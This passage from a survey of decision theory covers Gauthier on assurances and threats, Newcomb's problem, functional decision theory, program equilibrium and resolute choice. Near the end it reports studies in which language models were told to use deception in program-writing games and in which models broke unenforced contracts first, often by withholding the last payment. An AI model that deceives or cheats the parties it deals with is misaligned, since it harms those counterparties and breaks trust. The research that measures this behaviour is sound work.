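Levy's main objection is that a rational course of action can include an irrational act. Gauthier counts the course as rational because it has a better outcome than the alternative. By the same reasoning, we should judge drinking by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking, and drinking has the worse outcome because it causes a day's illness. Gauthier insists that we should judge drinking only as part of the course, but Levy finds no argument for treating acts and courses differently. Even if people do better in the long run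 by sticking to good courses of action, it doesn't follow that every act in those courses is rational.

This shows that Gauthier hasn't proved his conclusion, but not that the conclusion is false. Gauthier denies that acts have a standard of their own, so he would reject judging acts the way we judge courses of action. His case depends on whether a theory is seriously defective if it implies that a rational agent must sometimes outwit her own rationality. Levy accepts that she sometimes must. This means that a rational person may well have to go without the million dollars, while someone with mistaken views about rationality collects it. McClennen's theory of resolute choice supports drinking the toxin, but Bratman, who also thinks that plans matter to rationality, rejects Gauthier's answer.

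### Threats and bad luck

The test treats threats differently from assurances. An assurance succeeds when the agent ends up having to keep it, as Anna does after Ben has helped her, whereas a threat succeeds when the agent never has to carry it out. By Gauthier's definition, carrying out a threat would leave the agent worse off, so "If you don't help me, I won't help you" is not a threat when she would lose nothing by refusing to help.

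If the farmer's threat fails and she abandons the lane, she will be worse off than if she had never threatened her neighbour. So she shouldn't abandon it. Because she can work this out beforehand, she can't sincerely make the threat. The same goes for any threat considered on its own, unless the agent has misjudged the costs. Gauthier had defended deterrence for years and found this conclusion slightly embarrassing, but he wasn't altogether unhappy about it.

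He was less happy with what the test implies about assurances that involve risk. In his example, recast here with Anna and Ben, Ben gets 9 by harvesting alone and 10 if they help each other. Anna gets 5 if neither helps. If Ben helps her, chance then determines what she will get if she helps him in return. There is an 80 per cent chance that it will be 8 and a 20 per cent chance that it will be 0. If she stays at home after he has helped her, she gets 10 and he gets 0.

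If she could assure Ben that she would return his help whatever happened, he would accept, because he would get 10 instead of the 9 he gets by harvesting alone. Her expected utility would be 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is better than 5. But she knows that if she is unlucky, keeping her word will leave her with 0, when she would have had 5 if she had never given it. By the test, she should then break her word. So she can sincerely assure him only that she will return his help if she is lucky. That assurance is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to Ben, which is less than 9, so he refuses, and Anna is left with 5.

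The obvious repair is to return to Gauthier's 1984 view. Anna would then ask only whether it was rational to give the assurance, given what she knew when she gave it. If it was, she would keep it even when she was unlucky, and Ben could rely on her. But the same rule would require the farmer to abandon her lane and the leader to launch her missiles. Gauthier now thinks this ignores what the farmer and the leader learn when their threats fail, which is that making the threat was not the best course, however reasonable it seemed. In the original story, by contrast, Anna's assurance has had exactly the result she wanted when Ben helps her.

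It is not obvious that this discovery should matter so much. Losing a bet at good odds doesn't show that it was a bad bet, and Anna knew about the 20 per cent chance from the start. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, adds that even an ordinary assurance requires an agent to give up an advantage she could take. Someone who keeps such an assurance is at least better off for having given it, whereas someone who carries out a threat is not better off for having made it. But if a rational agent can knowingly choose the worse of two acts to keep an assurance, Gauthier needs to explain why she can't do so to carry out a threat.

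### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Part of Gauthier's answer is that people seldom make commitments one at a time. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Suppose the policy has saved the firm $10 million by deterring price cuts, and retaliating against a competitor who has cut prices anyway will cost $2 million. This threat fails the test on its own, but it is part of the policy, so the right comparison is with having had no such policy. The firm will still be $8 million ahead after retaliating, so retaliating is rational.

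Policies also make risky assurances possible. If Anna had a policy of giving unconditional assurances whenever the odds favoured her, she might lose less from an unlucky harvest than she had gained, or could expect to gain, from the policy. She could then keep her word even when she was unlucky, and Ben would have reason to help her.

But counting past benefits brings back a difficulty from Parfit's desert island case. The test seems to imply that someone whose policy of ignoring threats once saved her life should now die rather than hand over the coconut.

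The extension to policies does not justify nuclear deterrence. Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the person who made it. Suppose that without a threat, a leader's country is certain to be attacked and lose 100. If she sincerely threatens to retaliate, the chance of an attack falls to 1 per cent, but the country would lose 1,000 if it were attacked and she retaliated. The expected loss from making the threat is only 10, so making it looks much better than not making it. But if the threat fails and she retaliates, the country loses 1,000 instead of 100, and no other benefit of her policy is likely to make up the difference. Retaliating would therefore be irrational. Since she knows this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat or adopt any policy that would require her to make it.

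Gauthier accepts this result and withdraws his earlier defence of deterrence. MacIntosh objects that the new theory protects the leader from an unlikely disaster by exposing her to one that is certain, which is a strange way to make her life go best. He also points out that she might be able to have herself brainwashed into wanting revenge, so that she could sincerely threaten it. Her life would probably go better if she did, so it seems she should do it by Gauthier's standard for acts, but his standard for intentions rules out the intention she would acquire. MacIntosh concludes that the theory's advice is contradictory. At the very least, the leader would have to get around her own rationality, which is what Gauthier objected to in Kavka's treatment of the toxin puzzle.

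### On the whole or through time

Gauthier admits that he hasn't entirely escaped this complaint, since no account of reasons can make a life go best as judged from every point in it. Judged before an attack, the leader's life would go best if she could sincerely threaten to retaliate, but judged afterward, it would go best if she didn't retaliate. If she always abides by her earlier reasoning, she will knowingly persist in a course that is ruining her. But if she can revise that reasoning in light of what she has learned, she can't sincerely make the threat when she needs it.

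Deciding from which point to judge a way of deliberating is a problem even for ordinary assurances. MacIntosh's objection to constrained maximisation, which he calls the reversion problem, applies here too. Once Ben has harvested Anna's crop, she does best to revert to maximising act by act. Gauthier can resist this objection only if he judges her way of deliberating by its effect on her life as a whole, including the help she has already received.

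Gauthier suggests judging acts indirectly, by judging ways of deliberating. In *Figuring Out How to Proceed with Evaluation After Figuring Out What Matters*, Andreou (2016) finds this suggestion misleading because even the most direct judgement of an intentional act involves judging ways of deliberating about what to do. We can't fully describe what someone is intentionally doing without describing how she is deliberating. Andreou thinks the disagreement is better described as one about whether to judge acts and ways of deliberating on the whole or through time.

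Intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it is much better than doing neither if we judge the course as a whole, but if we judge afresh at each moment, there is no reason to drink once the money has been paid. Judging ways of deliberating instead of acts doesn't favour either answer, since we can also judge a way of deliberating afresh at each moment, as MacIntosh does. Gauthier's test combines the two ways of judging. The woman with the toxin must drink it because the whole course has been good for her, but the leader may abandon her threat because things have turned out badly, even though making the threat was the better bet.

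## Agents whose choices others can predict or read

The woman with the toxin has to satisfy a machine that detects what she intends. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent's payoff depends partly on a prediction of what she will do. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday a highly reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and left it empty if he expected her to two-box.

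Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. On average, they get:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One-boxers get more on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

But the predictor filled the boxes yesterday, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in them. If the million is there, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Either way, she gets $1,000 more by taking both.

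The instruction to maximise expected utility does not settle what she should do, because it leaves open which probabilities to use. According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that she expects to bring about the best results, given her beliefs about the things she can't affect. According to evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the act with the highest expected utility on the supposition that she performs it. In symbols, causal decision theorists maximise $U$ and evidential decision theorists maximise $V$:

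$$U(A)=\sum_{K}P(K)\,u(A,K)\qquad\qquad V(A)=\sum_{K}P(K\mid A)\,u(A,K)$$

Here $K$ ranges over the circumstances the agent might be in. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is either full or empty. If she thinks it is full with probability $q$, the causal value of taking one box is 1,000,000$q$ dollars, and the causal value of taking both is 1,000,000$q$ + 1,000 dollars. So by causal value she should take both, whatever $q$ is. The evidential values are the averages above, so by evidential value she should take one.

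The two theories can also disagree about the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a prisoner knows that her partner thinks so much like her that they make the same choice 99 per cent of the time. Her silence is good evidence that he will stay silent too, but doesn't cause him to. Given that she stays silent, she can expect 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 0 = 7.92. Given that she confesses, she can expect 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.05. So evidential decision theory implies that she should stay silent, while causal decision theory still implies that she should confess.

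### If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the charge that causal decision theory defeats itself, since among agents who care only about money, those who follow the theory will foreseeably end up with less of it than those who don't.

The averages alone don't prove that the poorer agents chose irrationally. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that the average return on an option is its evidential expected value, so anyone who assumes that people should maximise it has assumed evidential decision theory. He thinks one-boxers should instead argue that the best explanation of why they are richer than two-boxers is that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

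Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave another explanation in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). If someone predicts people's choices well and richly rewards the irrational choices he predicts, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the predictor had rewarded irrationality in advance. The typical two-boxer could only have left with $1,000 or nothing, and she got the $1,000. The typical one-boxer could have had $1,001,000 but left $1,000 of it behind.

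Wells illustrates this reply with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people he judges to have blue eyes, instead of people he predicts will take one box. Suppose blue-eyed people usually take one box and everyone else usually takes both. Then one-boxers are far richer, but only because the observer favours blue eyes. A blue-eyed person who knows her eye colour should still take both boxes.

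One-boxers can object that thinking cannot change someone's eye colour, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to how people think. This difference is real, but it matters only if an agent should give weight now to benefits she owes to being a certain kind of agent. Gauthier and Parfit disagreed on that question in Anna's case. In *Richness and Rationality* (2018), Adam Bales concludes that the argument from wealth does not resolve the dispute about causal decision theory.

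Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the claim that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get rich. He compares them with people in Frankfurt cases, such as a man who decides to stay in a room, unaware that someone would have forced him to stay if he had been about to leave. Philosophers who use these cases usually hold that the man had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't defend two-boxers by saying that they had no opportunity to get rich.

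### Cases in which one-boxers end up poorer

Lewis looked for a case in which two-boxers could use the taunt against one-boxers, and concluded that there wasn't one. Suppose a predictor convincingly announces that he will reward people in advance for choosing what evidential decision theory counts as irrational. Making that choice would then be excellent news, so evidential decision theory would count it as rational, and the description of the case contradicts itself.

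Wells gets round this with a game in which nobody rewards any choice. The toss of a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player must take the box, and can either have it for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay for the box, and then sets a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and he predicted that she would take it for free, he turns the light on.
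- If it contains the bill and he predicted that she would pay, he turns the light off.
- Otherwise he tosses another coin to decide.

The player can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is never wrong, her options have these evidential values in dollars, leaving out the $2,000:

| What she knows | Paying for the box | Taking it for free |
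|---|---|---|
| She has not looked | −2,000 | 1,000 |
| The light is on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| The light is off | −3,667 | −4,000 |

If the light is on and she pays for the box, he must have predicted that she would. The light would have been off if the box had contained the bill, so she is sure to find the cheque. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only two in three. Paying for the box is also better news when the light is off, so a follower of evidential decision theory will waste $3,000 whatever she sees. She knows this beforehand and wants to avoid it, so she pays the $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 a game on average. A follower of causal decision theory looks, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 a game.

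This case is closer than Newcomb's problem to the kind of self-defeat in Anna's case. The evidential reasoner pays to protect herself from a choice that she will think is right when she makes it. She would do as well as the causal reasoner if she could bind herself in advance to take the box for free, and her defenders might say that she lacks only this ability. Wells answers that the causal reasoner lacks it too and still does better.

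In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells has not described a single decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed finds four problems that Wells might have in mind, and argues that evidential reasoners do at least as well as causal reasoners in each. He also offers his own case, in which causal reasoners have the same opportunities as evidential reasoners but end up poorer.

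Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains the complaint behind this. On this complaint, the comparison is unfair because the two kinds of player expect to choose differently after looking at the light, and so have different evidence when they decide whether to look. Weatherson thinks this proves too much, since it would also make the original argument from wealth unfair. Someone who expects to take one box in Newcomb's problem also has different evidence about the opaque box from someone who expects to take both.

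He then gives a case that avoids the complaint. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down". A very accurate predictor, who has not seen the coin but has predicted what she would say for each result, hears her answer and guesses how it landed. She gets:

| Coin | She says | If he guesses correctly | If he guesses wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
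| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

Everyone says "up" after heads. After tails, an evidential reasoner says "down". The predictor will have expected this and will guess correctly, so she gets 44. If she said "up", he would probably have expected that too and would be guessing at random, so she could expect only 34, the average of 28 and 40. But because she answers differently after heads and tails, the predictor can always tell how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

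Causal decision theorists disagree about what to say after tails. On the version the philosopher Dmitri Gallow defends, the player should say "up". She then says "up" every time, so the predictor learns nothing from her answer. She gets 40, 400, 28 or 40 with equal probability, an average of 127.

Weatherson thinks that nearly any theory can beat nearly any other in some case, and he isn't arguing for Gallow's theory, which does worse in Newcomb's problem. He also notes that the result here depends on the 400, and that the evidential reasoner would be richer if it were less than 60. Yet the 400 is available only after heads, when both players say the same thing, and is irrelevant to what either should say after tails. The argument from wealth is therefore about which theory an agent would have been best off adopting before the game, whereas evidential and causal decision theorists both judge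 a choice by looking ahead from the moment of choosing.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees that evidential reasoners' riches don't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalise to other problems. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a fictional two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates, not how much she has. On this view the two-boxer can take credit for the $1,000 she picks up, but the one-boxer gets none for the million that was already in the box.

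### The stranded traveller

Neither theory helps someone who has already received the benefit. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver nearby, a stranger, a large reward for driving him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He also can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Suppose he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell that he doesn't mean his promise and leaves him in the desert.

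Parfit's traveller is in Anna's position with more at stake. Causal decision theory implies that he shouldn't pay once he is home, since paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. Evidential decision theory implies the same, since he already knows that the driver rescued him, so paying would give him no further evidence of it. So a driver who can read him will leave him behind whichever of these theories he follows.

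### Choosing the output of a procedure

Some researchers concluded that causal and evidential decision theory both misidentify what an agent chooses. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should think of herself as a computation and take account of other computations whose results are correlated with hers. An agent who follows this theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with others like her in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares replaced it with functional decision theory in a 2017 paper of that name, which Benjamin Levinstein and Soares defended in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

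A functional decision theorist asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where something runs or models that procedure. In Newcomb's problem she reasons like this:

1. The predictor was reliable because he worked out what her procedure would select.
2. If the procedure selects one box, he will have predicted this and she will get $1,000,000.
3. If it selects both, he will have predicted that, and she will get $1,000.
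4. So she takes one box.

The traveller can reason in the same way. The driver is judging whether the traveller's procedure will select paying when they reach his home. If it will, the traveller gets home and loses the reward; otherwise he stays in the desert. So he pays, even though he is already home.

Unlike evidential decision theory, functional decision theory doesn't treat a mere correlation between an act and an outcome as a reason for choosing. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Smoking may then be evidence that someone has the gene, but the gene doesn't model anyone's deliberation, so a functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking will smoke. The theory is closer to Gauthier's view, since both count what an agent gains from the way she deliberates. But Gauthier's agent keeps an assurance because she gave it, whereas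 a functional decision theorist would pay a driver who rescued her without asking for an assurance, provided he did so because he predicted she would pay.

The most striking objection is in William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. If she had predicted left, she would have left the bomb out. The predictor made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is alone in the universe, so nobody else will ever learn what she chose.

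If the agent's procedure selects the left box, she has a one in $10^{24}$ chance of burning to death and otherwise saves $100. If it selects the right box, she almost always pays $100. Functional decision theory therefore implies that she should take the left box unless she values her life at more than about $10^{26}$ dollars. Causal and evidential decision theory both imply that she should pay the $100, because she can see the bomb.

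Defenders can reply that agents who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it and do better than agents who would pay. This is true, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that rational choice depends on the situation one is actually in. The case resembles Parfit's desert island, where Gauthier first said that the threat-ignorer should die for a coconut and later changed his mind. It is hard to see how a functional decision theorist could follow him. If seeing the bomb were a good enough reason for her to change her mind, the predictor would have foreseen it, and she would lose the advantage the theory was meant to secure.

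Wolfgang Schwarz gives an odder example in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). A man knows that having a child will make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So the theory implies that he should have a child, although he already exists and having a child will only make him miserable.

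MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same procedure. If one calculator shows the right answers and another shows them all with the opposite sign, someone could describe them as computing the same function in different notations or as computing two different functions. A predictor's method could fall anywhere between noticing a telltale feature of the agent and simulating her whole brain. A functional decision theorist takes both boxes in the first case and one box in the second, so at some point between them a tiny change in the method must reverse her choice. She must also ask what would happen if a procedure gave a different output from the one it gives. For a fixed mathematical function this is impossible, and there is no generally accepted account of how to reason about impossible suppositions.

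### Programs that read each other's code

These difficulties about what counts as the same procedure disappear if each player has the other's source code. Suppose that each prisoner submits a computer program that will choose for her after reading the other prisoner's program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied such games in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a better payoff by changing only her own program.

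One simple program compares the other program's text with its own. If the two match exactly, it stays silent, and otherwise it confesses. With the prisoners' payoffs:

- If both prisoners submit this program, the texts match, both programs stay silent, and each prisoner gets 8.
- If one prisoner submits anything else, the other's program confesses. She then gets 5 if her own program confesses and 0 if it stays silent.

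Neither prisoner can improve on 8 by switching programs, so this pair is an equilibrium, even though the prisoners play only once and nobody outside the game enforces anything. Two programs that always confess are also in equilibrium, because a prisoner who switched would either still get 5 or drop to 0.

The prisoners get 8 while still maximising act by act. Submitting the matching program is each prisoner's best act if she expects the other to submit it, and afterwards she has nothing left to decide. Having them submit programs changes the game, as Binmore said of visible dispositions.

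The matching program is also fragile, because a stray space in one copy would make both programs confess. Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues presented less fragile programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). One of these programs searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one.

Two such programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. They don't wait for each other forever, as Mintoff worried constrained maximisers would. Let *C* be the statement that both programs cooperate.

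1. Suppose that *C* has a proof. Each program would then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate, and *C* would be true.
2. This reasoning is itself a proof that if *C* is provable, *C* is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, whenever a suitable formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement itself.
4. So *C* has a proof, both programs find it if they can search for long enough, and both cooperate.

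The two programs can have different text and even be in different programming languages. They also can't be exploited, since each cooperates only when it has proved that the other will. But they cooperate with programs that always cooperate, when they could gain more by defecting. Barasz and his colleagues described a program that cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with copies of itself and with the simpler proof-searching program, but exploits unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

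### Language models that write strategies and contracts

Language models can now write such programs themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could read strategies. They gave the models the code of 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and about 84 per cent of the time with all the names in the code scrambled.

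The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. Each program could read its opponent's code during play, and after every ten-round match the models saw the code that had just played and could write new programs. Some models were told to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, both the honest and the deceptive types could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, collecting coins on a grid, the plain maximisers always took over.

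The experiment gives little support to program equilibrium as a route to cooperation. The programs used their opponents' code much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple strategies that copied the other player's last move. These strategies work because the players meet again, so they would not be possible in a one-shot dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier study in which learning agents that could see each other's strategies failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

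*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts written in ordinary English instead of code. In its main setting, a customer and a caterer first negotiate prices, deliveries and payments. They then take turns paying and delivering for 11 weeks, while the caterer's costs and supplies vary by chance. Nothing enforces the contract, so either side can break it.

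They prove a theorem about an agent that treats its own plan as binding, which is McClennen's resolute choice applied to contracts. The other party decides whether to accept a contract, and if it does, the agent either performs its part or exploits the other party. The agent does best by planning to perform, and actually performing, under three conditions:

- Both sides do better if both perform than if they make no deal.
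- The other party does worse if exploited than with no deal.
- The other party knows the agent's plan before it accepts.

The farmers meet all three, so Anna does best by planning to return Ben's help. The theorem assumes that she will carry out whatever plan she adopts, so it shows why being able to carry out her plan is valuable, but not why she should help Ben once her own crop is in.

The second condition fails when the cheating is mild. Suppose Anna plans to bring in only part of Ben's crop, which would leave her with 9 instead of 8 and him with 6. Ben can see her plan but helps her anyway, because he would get only 5 by harvesting alone. Anna therefore does better by cheating a little. A further theorem covers cases in which the other party might cheat too. In these cases, the agent should plan to perform only as long as the other party does. This plan deters early cheating but does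 not always deter late cheating, because the agent may have little left to withhold by the end.

The researchers tested three recent models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, and told them simply to maximise their own utility. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal would have. To study separately whether the models kept their contracts, the researchers gave them ready-made ones and paired them with programs, including one that kept the contract until the other side broke it. Against that program, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90 per cent of its games as the customer, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. As caterers, the models broke the contract first in 16 to 42 per cent of games. The models were no more reliable when contracts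 were easier to fulfil.

The theorems don't rule out breaches such as withholding the last payment. In one sample contract, the customer owed $180 in total, and the last instalment was $6. A caterer who expected to lose the $6 would probably still have signed.

Cheating was more profitable here for customers, with GPT-5.6 Sol averaging 366 and a program that kept its contracts averaging 344. This doesn't count against the theorem, because the models took over contracts that were already in force and faced programs that couldn't know their plans. The models had nothing to gain by being the kind of agent that keeps its word, so their position was more like Anna's after Ben has helped her than before. They broke far fewer contracts when the researchers instructed them not to break one first, or told them that they would deal with the same party again. When given both messages, the models earned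 roughly as much as the contract-keeping program did as customers, and substantially less than it did as caterers.

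## Carrying out a plan one would now reject

A customer who withholds the last payment lets someone else down, but an agent can also let itself down by making a good plan and then failing to carry it out. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses longs to hear the Sirens sing, but knows their song will lure him into danger. So he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he struggles to get free. This is precommitment, an arrangement made now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive.

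In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen distinguishes three ways of choosing when one's later choices may upset one's plans:

- **Myopic choice** is picking whatever plan looks best now, without asking whether one will carry it out, and then picking again at the next step. A myopic Ulysses sails past untied, fully intending to hold his course, and turns towards the Sirens when he hears them.
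- **Sophisticated choice** is predicting one's later choices and picking the best plan one will in fact carry out. A sophisticated Ulysses knows he can't listen safely with his hands free. If he has a rope, he uses it, and if he hasn't, he stays out of earshot.
- **Resolute choice** is adopting the best plan and carrying it out because one adopted it, without precommitment. A resolute Ulysses listens with his hands free and holds his course.

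The first two come from the economist Robert Strotz's 1956 study of consumers who kept departing from their own spending plans. McClennen added the third.

### Planning to gamble

The song changes what Ulysses wants, but agents can also depart from their plans when their tastes stay the same. Suppose that Ruth prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Many people are drawn to both preferences. Certainty is attractive, but once a prize is unlikely, an extra 5 per cent chance of winning seems to matter less than an extra $1,000.

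Expected utility theory does not allow this combination. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, Ruth's first preference implies that $u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$. Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives $0.25\,u(3000) > 0.2\,u(4000)$, which contradicts her second preference. She violates the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers one prospect to another should still prefer it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third prospect. The economist Maurice Allais made a similar pattern famous with larger sums. Lotito writes in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that it is the most common pattern in experiments.

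Now suppose that Ruth faces this decision tree:

1. There is a 75 per cent chance that she gets nothing and the game ends.
2. Otherwise she chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000.

At the start, planning to gamble gives her a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 per cent chance of $4,000, and planning to take the sure sum gives her a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. So her best plan is to gamble. But if she reaches the choice, she will prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. She will have learned only that she has been lucky so far, a possibility she already took into account when she made her plan.

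A myopic Ruth plans to gamble and then takes the $3,000. A sophisticated Ruth foresees this, so she doesn't count gambling among the plans she can follow. Suppose someone offers to choose the gamble for her, for $50 in advance. She will pay if, after subtracting the fee, she still prefers the gambling plan to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. She then ends up with $3,950 if the gamble succeeds and loses $50 otherwise. A resolute Ruth gambles when the time comes and ends up with $4,000 or nothing. Whatever happens, she is $50 better off than if she had paid.

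Etchart-Vincent (2002) points out in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* that people use precommitment for two purposes. Someone who has settled for a second-best plan, such as never drinking, may throw away her bottles to make sure she sticks to it. Someone else may use outside help to carry out the plan she prefers, such as having one drink and stopping. Ruth's $50 is for the second purpose. In both cases, precommitment adds an option to the decision tree, so it can't help someone who doesn't have that option.

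### Separability

Resolute choice conflicts with separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. At any point in a decision tree where the agent has to choose, separability requires her to choose as she would if the part of the tree she can still reach were a new problem with no history. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson states it as a principle about rationality, on which the parts of the tree that the agent can't reach from a point don't affect which options are rational there.

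If Ruth faced the choice as a new problem, she would take the $3,000. Separability therefore requires her to take it when she reaches the choice by following her plan, too. If she is resolute, she gambles instead and so violates separability.

McClennen shows that an agent with preferences like Ruth's cannot meet all of these conditions:

1. She ranks plans the same way whether she will carry them out step by step or by a single choice at the start.
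2. At each later point, she chooses as her best plan requires. (This is called dynamic consistency.)
3. She satisfies separability.

If Ruth could settle everything by one choice at the start, she would choose the gambling plan. By condition 1, it is also her best plan when she has to act step by step. Condition 2 then requires her to gamble on arrival, but condition 3 requires her to take the $3,000. Myopic Ruth gives up condition 2. Sophisticated Ruth gives up condition 1, because she rejects the plan she would have chosen if one choice could settle everything. An agent who maximises expected utility, and revises her probabilities correctly as she learns, never has to give up any of the three conditions.

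### Money pumps

Many theorists argued that preferences like Ruth's are at fault because they would lead an agent to make choices that are bad by its own standard. McClennen replies in the chapter *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective* that the trouble typically comes from choosing myopically. The next chapter, *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), adds that a sophisticated agent will sometimes pay someone a fee even though it could do better, however things turned out, by acting for itself.

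This argument is pragmatic because its test for a way of choosing is how well the agent does. It is attractive because the only standard it uses is Ruth's own preferences. She cares about money, and being resolute leaves her with more than paying the fee would.

Gustafsson uses the same kind of case to argue for the opposite conclusion. He defends money-pump arguments, which are meant to show that certain preferences are irrational because they would lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a simple example. Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a dollar each time to swap his computer for one he prefers. He starts with C and $100. After trading C for B, B for A, and A for C, he has C again and $97.

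*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) discusses money pumps that work even on agents who look ahead. In one that Gustafsson uses, Alex starts with A and can pay a dollar to keep it and receive no more offers. If he refuses, he can swap A for B, and if he refuses again, he can swap A for C. He would accept the last swap because he prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave him with C, so he would accept B instead. Foreseeing this, he sees the first choice as one between B and A minus a dollar, and he pays the dollar, even though he could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

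Gustafsson's argument for independence has the same structure as Ruth's case. Ruth begins with the plan to gamble and pays to secure it because she expects to abandon it otherwise. Gustafsson and McClennen both think something has gone wrong when she pays. Gustafsson assumes separability and blames her preferences, whereas McClennen thinks she can keep her preferences if she gives up separability. We can't tell from the case alone which of them is right, and much depends on whether it is rational for Ruth to gamble when she would rather have the $3,000.

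### Acting against one's preferences

When the resolute Ruth arrives and gambles, it seems that either she still prefers the $3,000 and is acting against her preferences, or she now prefers the gamble and her preferences have changed. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments.

Suppose she follows the plan against her preferences. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational, since her preferences are supposed to reflect everything she cares about. A defender could say that following the plan is better than what she could have expected without it, much as Gauthier's 1994 test compares keeping a commitment with never having made one. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no reason to follow it now. The alternative to gambling is now $3,000, which she prefers, so the plan no longer serves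 her ends.

She might instead have changed her preferences when she adopted the plan. Gustafsson says that this concedes the argument, because if she has to give up her original preferences to avoid exploitation, they still look irrational. Changing one's preferences is also a further option, like hiring someone to make the choice. If the decision tree doesn't include that option, she can't use it, and if it does, the drawbacks of using it may outweigh the benefits. He makes the same objection to the idea that adopting a plan leaves her unable to depart from it, and adds that people generally still seem able to break plans they have made.

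These objections count more against using resolute choice to defend Ruth's preferences than against recommending it to her. If she could change her preferences at will and with no downside, she would avoid the fee, whatever that implied about her original preferences.

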